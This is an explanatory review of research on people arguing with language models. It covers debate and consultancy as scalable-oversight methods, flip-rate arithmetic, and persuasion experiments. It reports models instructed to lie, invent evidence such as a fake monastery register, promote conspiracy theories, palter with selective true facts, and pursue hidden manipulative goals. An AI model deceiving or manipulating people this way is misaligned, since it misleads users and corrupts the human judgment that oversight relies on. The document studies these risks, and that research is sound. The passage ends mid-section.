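# What happens when people argue with language models instead of judging them

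## The roles a person can take, and how the result is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to reply to whatever a person types. People mostly ask these models for answers, but they can also argue with them. The person doubts what the model has written, the model writes a defense, and one of them may change position. Psychologists and political scientists study these arguments to learn how far a model can change people's opinions. AI safety researchers are interested in whether arguing with a model leaves a person with a better or worse idea of what is true, because developers rely on human judgment to train and supervise their models.

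### Why people check models that know more than they do

Developers commonly refine a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's outputs, a second program learns to predict their scores, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that the second program rates highly. The method depends on people's ability to judge the outputs, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) treats as a fundamental limitation. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the scorers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful.

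*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists mathematical proofs, software engineering and tricky medical diagnoses as work where people can no longer simply check the output. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) gives a more everyday example. Someone with little programming experience describes an application in ordinary language, the model writes the whole system, and the person has neither the attention nor the training to review the code. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

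Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), these methods should keep supplying reliable labels, reward signals or critiques after models have passed broadly human-level performance. Having other models do the scoring would save human labour, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. And the goals developers want a model to learn are human goals, the starting point of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018).

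Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks by what a person can still do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can recognise success in others they cannot perform, such as making a robot do a backflip. In harder tasks, the answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. For these they propose debate, an oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. In their example about choosing a holiday, one model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to its end, without knowing every fact about both places. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving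 and colleagues leave to be tested by experiment.

Making the person the judge has practical advantages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) defines an oversight method as something that must produce a training signal, and a verdict provides one in the form of a label or a probability. Human time is also scarce, and Irving and colleagues expect a program that has learned to predict human verdicts to replace most of them. They also point out that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Two copies of one model are automatically matched in strength, unlike a person and a model that knows more.

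In everyday use, by contrast, a model's overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They compare this to consultancy, an oversight method in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate and as a worst case of RLHF, with the consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time.

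### From watching to bargaining

An observer reads, hears or watches an argument without contributing to it. In the plain form of debate used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models that could read a science-fiction story argued for three rounds over a comprehension question. A judge who had not seen the story then read the transcript and picked an answer. An observer can compare the two cases and notice an evasion, but cannot introduce an objection that neither side raises.

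A judge who asks questions can influence what comes up next and decide when they have heard enough. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge had a turn of up to 750 characters for questions, comments or demands. The judge also stated a probability for each answer and chose between stopping and accepting a small penalty to hear another round. According to Zhang and colleagues, a person in this role can question a premise, ask for support for an inference, offer a counterexample, or request a test that can be run.

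A question yields evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. Suppose a model gives a conference organiser a timetable and says it contains no clashes. If the timetable must satisfy 50 requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty timetable will fail that check at least one time in 50. Asking the model how it avoided clashes may suggest where to look, but it doesn't guarantee any particular chance of finding a fault.

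A participant exchanges messages with the model and has a belief of their own, which the researchers measure. When the model attacks that belief, the participant can give their reasons for it and defend them. This role is close to that of a judge who questions the model. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people rule on a factual claim about COVID-19 and then question a consultant, whose assigned side sometimes matched the person's ruling and sometimes opposed it. The procedure was the same in both cases, but a person whose ruling the consultant opposed was defending an answer, and could be argued out of it even if it was correct.

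An opponent in a human-model debate argues to win. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which people took an assigned side and debated either OpenAI's GPT-4 or another person. An opponent can attack the other side's case and argue for a position they do not hold, so the winning side may be wrong.

When the person is a negotiator, they and the model exchange offers over a price or a set of terms, and nothing takes effect until both accept. The closest thing to a correct answer in a negotiation is the reservation value, the worst price or terms a negotiator should accept rather than walk away. Someone who could sell a used motorcycle elsewhere for $900 but lets a model talk them down to $850 has made a mistake, however reasonable the model's arguments sounded.

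A more involved person has more ways to expose a bad argument, but also reveals more of their reasoning for the model to respond to. Researchers cannot tell from theory alone which effect matters more. To separate the two, they need a comparison group such as yoked readers, who read the exact conversation that another person had with the model.

### Counting the answers gained and lost

Suppose people answer a question, argue with a model and then answer again. If the researchers know the correct answer, two rates describe the movement. The harmful flip rate, h, is the share of people with a correct answer who hold a wrong one after the exchange. The helpful flip rate, g, is the share of people with a wrong answer who hold the correct one after the exchange. Write a for accuracy before, the share of people who were right at the start. Of these, a fraction 1 − h stay right. Of the remaining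 1 − a, a fraction g join them:

accuracy after = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)g − ah. An exchange raises accuracy only when the share of answers gained, (1 − a)g, is larger than the share lost, ah.

Because h applies only to people who were right at first and g only to those who were wrong, accuracy can fall even when g is larger than h. If 70 of 100 people are right at first, with h = 20% and g = 40%, then 14 of the 70 switch to a wrong answer and 12 of the other 30 switch to the right one. Accuracy falls from 70% to 68%.

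Put another way, the ratio g/h has to exceed a/(1 − a), the odds that a person was right to begin with. Those odds climb steeply:

| Accuracy before | g must exceed h by a factor of | g needed if h = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | more than 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | more than 30% |
| 70% | 2.3 | more than 47% |
| 80% | 4 | more than 80% |
| 90% | 9 | impossible |

At 90%, the exchange would lose 18 correct answers in every 100, and there are only 10 wrong ones to put right.

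In real exchanges, people can end up less accurate even when true arguments persuade them more often than false ones. Rahman and colleagues recorded 223 sessions in which the consultant opposed the person's first ruling, which was right in 140 sessions and wrong in 83. The consultant corrected 74.7% of the wrong rulings when it argued for the truth and overturned 50.7% of the right ones when it argued for a falsehood. That made 62 rulings gained and 71 lost, so accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. The setting was harsh because this consultant contradicted everyone. A model that argued only for what it had good grounds to believe would attack fewer correct answers.

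The same formula appears in research on models that revise their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call 1 − h the "Confidence Level" and g the "Critique Score". When GPT-4 Turbo reviewed its answers to a set of mathematics problems, it abandoned only 3.2% of the correct ones and fixed 23.9% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because it had so few wrong answers to fix. They also found that the two rates tend to rise together. A prompt telling a smaller model, Llama3-8B, to look for errors raised g from 29.3% to 48.7% and h from 9.1% to 32.2%, averaged over three tests. If people behave similarly, advice to keep an open mind would help them fix more wrong answers but also lead them to abandon more correct ones.

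*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula to repeated rounds, treating both rates as constant. Under that assumption, accuracy moves towards g/(g + h) regardless of where it starts. In the worked example this limit is 67%, so arguing lowers the accuracy of a group that starts above 67% and raises that of a group that starts below it. Tests on models support the assumption of constant rates, but people may well grow warier or more tired from one round to the next, which could change their rates.

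Starting accuracy also limits how much harm an experiment can reveal. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judges had not read the stories at issue and began 91% of debates with a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had hardly any correct beliefs to be talked out of. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead recorded beliefs beforehand and arranged for about half the judges to start from a correct general view and half from a mistaken one, so that reversals in both directions would show.

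Published figures can use a different denominator from h. Rahman and colleagues report that 22.9% of all consultancy sessions with people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 went from right to wrong. Only 63.4% of those sessions began with a correct ruling, so h for this group is about 36% (22.9/63.4).

### Persuasion and accuracy

Many experiments report compliance, the share of final answers that match the side the persuader argued for, whatever the person believed before. Compliance can be higher than the flip rate because it includes people who would have chosen that answer anyway. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader steered them towards one of two answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, argued for the wrong answer, compliance was 45.7%. Accuracy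 was 70.2% among people who took the quiz alone and 55.1% under deceptive persuasion, a net loss of roughly 15 out of every 70 correct answers.

Studies of opinion usually measure a shift on a scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked adults in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with political statements, from 0 to 100. They measured the effect as the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. A person who moves from 90 to 60 also still agrees with the statement, while a smaller shift from 55 to 45 takes someone from agreeing to disagreeing.

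Other measures have similar gaps. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports both the size of the shift and the chance of any shift in the intended direction. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* found that GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponent, raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% compared with a human debater. That would raise a probability of 30% to about 44%, a much smaller increase than 81.7%.

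None of these figures measures whether people moved towards the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 points when told to argue for it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, so the size of the shift alone could not show which group had been misled. The direction could, because a separate fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, which means that lower belief was usually more accurate. The participants' own impressions would have been a poor substitute for the fact-check, since they rated the arguments for the conspiracies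 as stronger than the arguments against.

Most political opinions have no answer key like this. Researchers can still check the claims a model makes while arguing, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that people were wrong to change their opinions.

Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness separately from accuracy. They score a debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge picks its answer, so they can measure it even on questions whose answers nobody can check. To see how persuasiveness relates to accuracy, they needed questions with known answers. On those questions, with a model as judge, greater persuasiveness went with higher judge accuracy in debate and lower judge accuracy in consultancy.

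## How often people are argued out of correct answers

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues has an answer key but no answers from before the chat, so the harmful flip rate cannot be calculated directly. However, a control group took the quiz alone, and their scores put limits on how many correct answers the other participants gave up.

### A quiz with a persuader

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States in February 2025. They assigned 354 to be persuaders and gave the other 888 a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 exchanged messages with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions were true-or-false trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incans or the non-existent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest asked for forecasts, such as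 whether Tesla's share price would be higher two weeks later.

The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input. Each chat lasted two to three minutes, and each side had to send at least two messages. Everyone received £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most successful human persuaders earned another £10.

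Claude's instructions described the task as a role-playing game that the quiz taker had agreed to. Claude could lie and, if asked, had to pretend that it was steering the quiz taker towards the right answer. One trivia statement gave the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany as Luther, when it was Martin. Claude had to argue that the statement was true, and wrote that early documents called him Luther Martin. When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude cited the register of a monastery in Erfurt and some early letters. The quiz taker could not check this because the rules forbade web searches.

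When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people went along with it 45.7% of the time if the persuader was Claude and 35.4% if it was a human. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%. People working alone were 70.2% accurate. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had a smaller effect in both directions, with accuracy at 78.0% and 62.4%.

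Each quiz taker saw a mix of true and false arguments. Overall, Claude's partners answered about 69% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than the control group, who worked alone. But their average confidence was much higher, at 78.9% compared with 66.5%.

A follow-up with 559 people used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone were right 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the correct answer and fell to 57.8% when it argued for a wrong one. The follow-up had no human persuaders, but on the types of question that both experiments used, people followed DeepSeek's false arguments 34.7% of the time and those of the humans in the first experiment 28.2% of the time.

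Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14. Claude also used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, and people complied more with persuaders who used them. Liu and colleagues suggest that this show of certainty explains part of Claude's advantage. The evidence is only correlational, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

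### From compliance to a harmful flip rate

People working alone already gave the wrong answer 29.8% of the time, so the 45.7% compliance rate is not the share of people Claude talked out of a correct answer.

The control group makes it possible to estimate how many answers Claude actually changed. Suppose that Claude's partners would have done as well alone as the control group did, which is reasonable because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Then accuracy before the exchange is 70.2%, and the formula for accuracy after an exchange becomes

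55.1% = 70.2% × (1 − h) + 29.8% × g

which rearranges to

h = (15.1% + 29.8% × g) / 70.2%

Here g is the share of people who would have been wrong alone but gave the right answer after Claude argued for the wrong one. Since g can't be negative, h must be at least 15.1/70.2, or about 21.5%, which means Claude talked people out of at least one in five of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

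The true rate is higher if some people who would have been wrong alone ended up right, perhaps because they distrusted Claude and chose the opposite answer. If one in ten of those who would have been wrong did this, h would be about 26%. h cannot exceed 64%, which it would reach if everyone who ended up wrong would have been right alone. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, h was 50.7% when the consultant opposed people's first rulings.

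The 15.1-point loss has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the lower bound could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 29%. People working alone could move on after 20 seconds, while those in a chat had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If the extra time on its own would have helped people in the chat work out more answers, the loss caused by Claude is larger than the comparison shows.

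The forecasting questions also make the result less clear, because nobody knew the right answers at the time. A persuader assigned to the "right" answer argued that the trend of the past two weeks would continue, but the trend continued for only 14 of the 18 questions, so Claude was sometimes arguing for the truth when assigned to the "wrong" answer. Without the forecasts, false arguments lowered accuracy by roughly 19 points. Compliance with them was 40%, so about 60% of answers were still right, which implies that people working alone scored about 79%. The lower bound on h then rises to about 24%.

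### How often the persuader has to be right

Few models argue for the wrong answer half the time. To see what happens with a more honest or more accurate one, let p be the share of questions on which the persuader argues for the right answer. If each true argument adds as much accuracy as Claude's did, and each false one takes away as much, the average change in percentage points is

12.2p − 15.1(1 − p)

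This is positive only when p is greater than 15.1/27.3, or about 55%. The same calculation for the other persuaders gives the following results.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | After true arguments | After false arguments | h is at least | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 11% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 21.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 23% | 68% |

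A persuader can make people more accurate even when it is right less often than they are. One that argued for the right answer on 60% of questions would raise the accuracy of Claude's partners from 70.2% to about 71.5%. This is possible because true arguments corrected people who were wrong more often than false arguments misled people who were right.

The threshold depends heavily on which questions are included. Without the forecasts, it rises to about 58%. Liu and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group got right, since true arguments could add almost nothing on those questions while false ones could lower scores a lot. In that analysis, true arguments added 15.3 points and false ones subtracted 10.9, so the threshold falls to about 42%.

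A more serious problem is that people's trust depends on how often the persuader is wrong. Compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its true arguments did not fall significantly. After people had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their overall compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders' influence did not decline in this way.

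Claude's partners therefore had repeated chances to notice that something was wrong. A model that was right 95% of the time would give people far fewer chances. Each of its false arguments might lower accuracy by more than 15.1 points, but they would be rare enough that the model could still raise accuracy overall.

### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

Much of the interest in these conversations dates from a hopeful result in 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk most of them out of it over three rounds, answering the evidence each person had given. The others discussed a neutral topic with the model. Among people whose theory the model disputed, belief fell by about 20% on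 average, and the drop had not faded two months later.

In the first of that study's two main experiments, everyone started above the midpoint of the belief scale. By the end, 27.4% of the people whose theory the model disputed were below it, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If the theories were false, the helpful flip rate was about 27%. The study could not measure a harmful flip rate, because the model only argued against theories that participants believed at the start.

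In four experiments by Costello and colleagues (2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. The second used the ordinary version, which complied just as readily and tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

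| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Some people moved much further than these averages. One participant was 49% confident at first that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after ordinary GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence for the theory.

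The researchers then tried to reverse the effect on people who had heard a case for a theory. They told these people that the AI might have used false information, and a new copy of GPT-4o read the conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. The chemtrail believer's confidence dropped to 10%. In the first experiment, average belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the original conversation.

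In the fourth experiment, people whom a model had argued out of a theory also went through this correction, and their belief in the theory stayed down. So people were not simply agreeing with whichever conversation came last. But the correction came within minutes, with a warning that the first model might have misled them. People misled by a chatbot in everyday life may not get a quick correction or a warning.

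Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took, prevented much of the harm in the third experiment. The model still lowered belief in the theory about as much as before, but it raised belief only about a third as much. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been in the second experiment. The new instructions also removed the model's permission to invent evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the demand for accuracy alone.

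A person who checks every statement a model makes could still reach the wrong conclusion, because accurate claims can mislead. A separate fact-checking model rated 22.8% of ordinary GPT-4o's claims for the theories as false. When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, that fell to 5.9%, but belief in the theories still rose. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick out suspicious-looking facts and omit the context that explains them. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate.

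The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Three of them promoted the theories in at least 88% of the conversations where they were supposed to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4%. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Safeguards can evidently prevent this kind of persuasion, but the other three developers had not built effective ones.

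The older results are limited evidence about current models. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the quiz dates from October 2024 and the version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so both are more than two years old. The four newer models were among the most advanced when the researchers tested them, but their developers have since released others. Those four changed beliefs more than GPT-4o had, though greater skill may not be the whole explanation. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation, and their participants were younger on average than those in the first two experiments.

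### Whether true arguments have an advantage

There is good reason to expect true claims to win arguments, because they usually have more evidence behind them and people tend to respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But someone in the middle of a conversation can rarely check what they are reading. An invented fact may therefore persuade them as well as a real one, and a liar can invent whatever sounds most convincing.

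Claude's true arguments seem to have been more persuasive than its false ones in the quiz, but the people who would have answered wrongly were also easier to persuade. If its true arguments never misled anyone and its false ones never corrected anyone, Claude corrected 12.2 of every 29.8 mistakes (41%) and spoiled 15.1 of every 70.2 correct answers (21.5%). Many of the people who would have been right simply knew that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or that Canberra is the capital of Australia, while many of those who would have been wrong were probably guessing.

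Costello and colleagues largely removed this imbalance by choosing people who were unsure, and the truth's advantage disappeared. The margin of error allows for an advantage of at most about one point on the 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. Among the newer models, Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive when arguing against the theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 were slightly more persuasive when arguing for them.

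Confidence would explain why the two sets of results differ. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) pooled four experiments on reasoning questions and found that models persuaded people 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The gap widened as people's initial confidence rose. People seem to be protected mainly by what they already know. If so, overseers are least protected on questions they cannot answer alone, where scalable oversight most needs that protection.

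The truth may also be unusually hard to argue for when the subject is a conspiracy theory, because people have often heard the official account already. Participants said that the model gave them more new information when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one. The truth might do better on a subject where both sides are equally unfamiliar.

Arguments for the truth were still more likely to produce large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False arguments more often produced small shifts, perhaps because they persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it.

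The other difference was in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the proportion rose by less than nine points with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to believe, but the posts were imaginary, so nobody's reputation was at risk.

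### Assigned lies and ordinary mistakes

In the quiz and the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue. In everyday use, a model may argue for a wrong answer because it has made a mistake. The effect on the person could be smaller, because a mistaken model may express some doubt, whereas Claude's instructions in the quiz ruled out disclaimers. The effect could also be larger, because someone who relies on a usually accurate assistant has less reason to be on guard than the quiz takers, who were warned that their partner might not be helpful and met false arguments often enough to become suspicious.

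The difficulty of the question also matters. In the quiz, Claude argued for falsehoods on randomly chosen questions, so it sometimes had to deny things that almost everyone knows. A model's own mistakes are probably more common on hard questions, where people have fewer correct answers to lose but are also less able to defend the ones they have.

Unintended errors can mislead people. *Beyond Detection* (2025) describes an automated fact-checking system that judges whether claims are true and explains its verdicts. Its correct explanations were about as effective as those of the fact-checking website Snopes. But when the system mistook a false claim for a true one, readers of its explanation became more likely to believe and share the claim, and when it mistook a true claim for a false one, they believed the claim less. Participants only read the explanations, so the result does not show whether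 they would have caught the errors by arguing with the system.

A model that hides its aim from the user but has not been told to deceive them falls between lying deliberately and making an honest mistake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model always had a hidden goal of steering the person towards one choice in public policy, finance or health. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive the person or make up information in the other. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour, so developers cannot work out how many people a model will mislead just by counting its manipulative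 messages.

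## Debates between people and models: who wins and who changes their mind

Whether pupils should wear school uniforms is a matter of opinion, so the harmful and helpful flip rates don't apply to debates about it. Researchers can still record who won and who changed their mind. These debates show how well people hold a position against a model, and whether people who lose a debate also change their minds.

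### Ten minutes against GPT-4

The 81.7% rise in odds came from an experiment that was still collecting data. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results, from 600 debates involving 900 people in the United States. Each person rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 and then learned which side they had to argue. They debated either GPT-4 or another participant, with four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Afterwards, the person rated their agreement again.

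Salvi and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved towards the side their opponent had argued, and nobody declared a winner. When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds of a higher rating were 81.2% greater than with an ordinary human opponent. They also reported this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive "64.4% of the time", which is easily mistaken for the share of debates GPT-4 won or the share of people who changed their minds.

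Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent's side. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which is a probability of about 55%. Now pick one person who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human. In 33% of such pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 ends up agreeing with their opponent. In 18%, only the other person does, and in the remaining 49% there is nothing to choose between them. If the ties are left out, GPT-4 comes out ahead in about 64% of pairs. The starting figure of 40% makes no difference to this, because the calculation reduces to

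1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

The increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, which would put GPT-4 ahead in 56% to 72% of untied pairs. On the five-point scale, the average difference was about a third of a point.

Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 21.9% compared with a human opponent, which could easily be chance. Humans who could see the information did no better than those who couldn't. The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent, but not that the data was the reason. The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction* that this finding resulted from a calculation error. The estimated benefit of the data is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but it is not statistically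 significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04 as first reported).

In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people's opinions tended to move away from their opponent's side and towards the side they had argued. Salvi and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which opinions hardened when people expressed them or met disagreement. GPT-4 may have succeeded partly by cancelling out the effect of people's own advocacy.

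Assigning sides at random also complicates what counts as persuasion. Someone who dislikes school uniforms might have had to defend them while GPT-4 argued against them. If that person ended up disliking uniforms even more, GPT-4 would be credited with a success, although it had only strengthened an opinion they already held. Salvi and colleagues also grouped the topics by how strong people's opinions on them usually are, from weakest (such as whether the penny should stay in circulation) to strongest (such as whether colleges should consider race in admissions). In the strongest group, GPT-4's advantage when it had personal data was no longer statistically significant, but each condition had only 50 debates there, too few to show that strong opinions make people harder to persuade.

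### Models against experienced debaters

The human opponents in that experiment were ordinary survey participants with a few minutes to write. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a model against stronger opponents. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters across 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Each debate had six turns. Five people rated each anonymised transcript and chose a winner.

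The model won 51.2% of the time, which would be 256 of the 500 verdicts. That is too close to half to call the model better or worse than its opponents as a group. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally gave it higher marks than the humans for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but similar marks for convincingness, evidence and originality.

The raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they named as the winner, human or model. It is hard to tell whether they named a side the winner because it had persuaded them, or moved towards its position because they had decided it won.

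In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well experts and models persuaded other people, rather than having the experts debate the models. The experts included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. The participants they tried to persuade rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell these participants whether their partner was a human or a model.

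Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 shifted opinions more than any group of humans did. The table shows the average shift compared with people who had discussed something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
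| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They trailed the models in the same round of the experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. Their own one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

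Holding the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked much better, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the groups of humans and models, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot separate the effect of having more to read from the effect of having less time to think about it.

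The result for slowed-down models fits part of what Salvi and colleagues found. They instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and without personal data its advantage over human opponents was not statistically significant. With personal data, however, it was more persuasive than the humans even though it still wrote less than they did, so models can probably gain an advantage in ways other than writing more.

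The persuasive effect of making many claims is worrying because the claims did not have to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Most people could not tell who was misleading them, even though they could question their partner throughout.

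Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Because a small part of the models' effect lasted, it is less likely that people had just been giving the researchers the answer they seemed to want. A single conversation may not matter much a year later, but many people now talk to models every day.

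### An earlier result in favour of humans

One early experiment found the opposite. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran 37 games in which up to six players debated in pairs for an hour about which of four diets best combined nutrition with concern for the climate. Some games had only students, some had only AI agents built on GPT-4 and Llama 2, and some had both. Players earned one point for each player they converted and three more if they held the most popular opinion at the end. The students did not know that any of the players might be AI.

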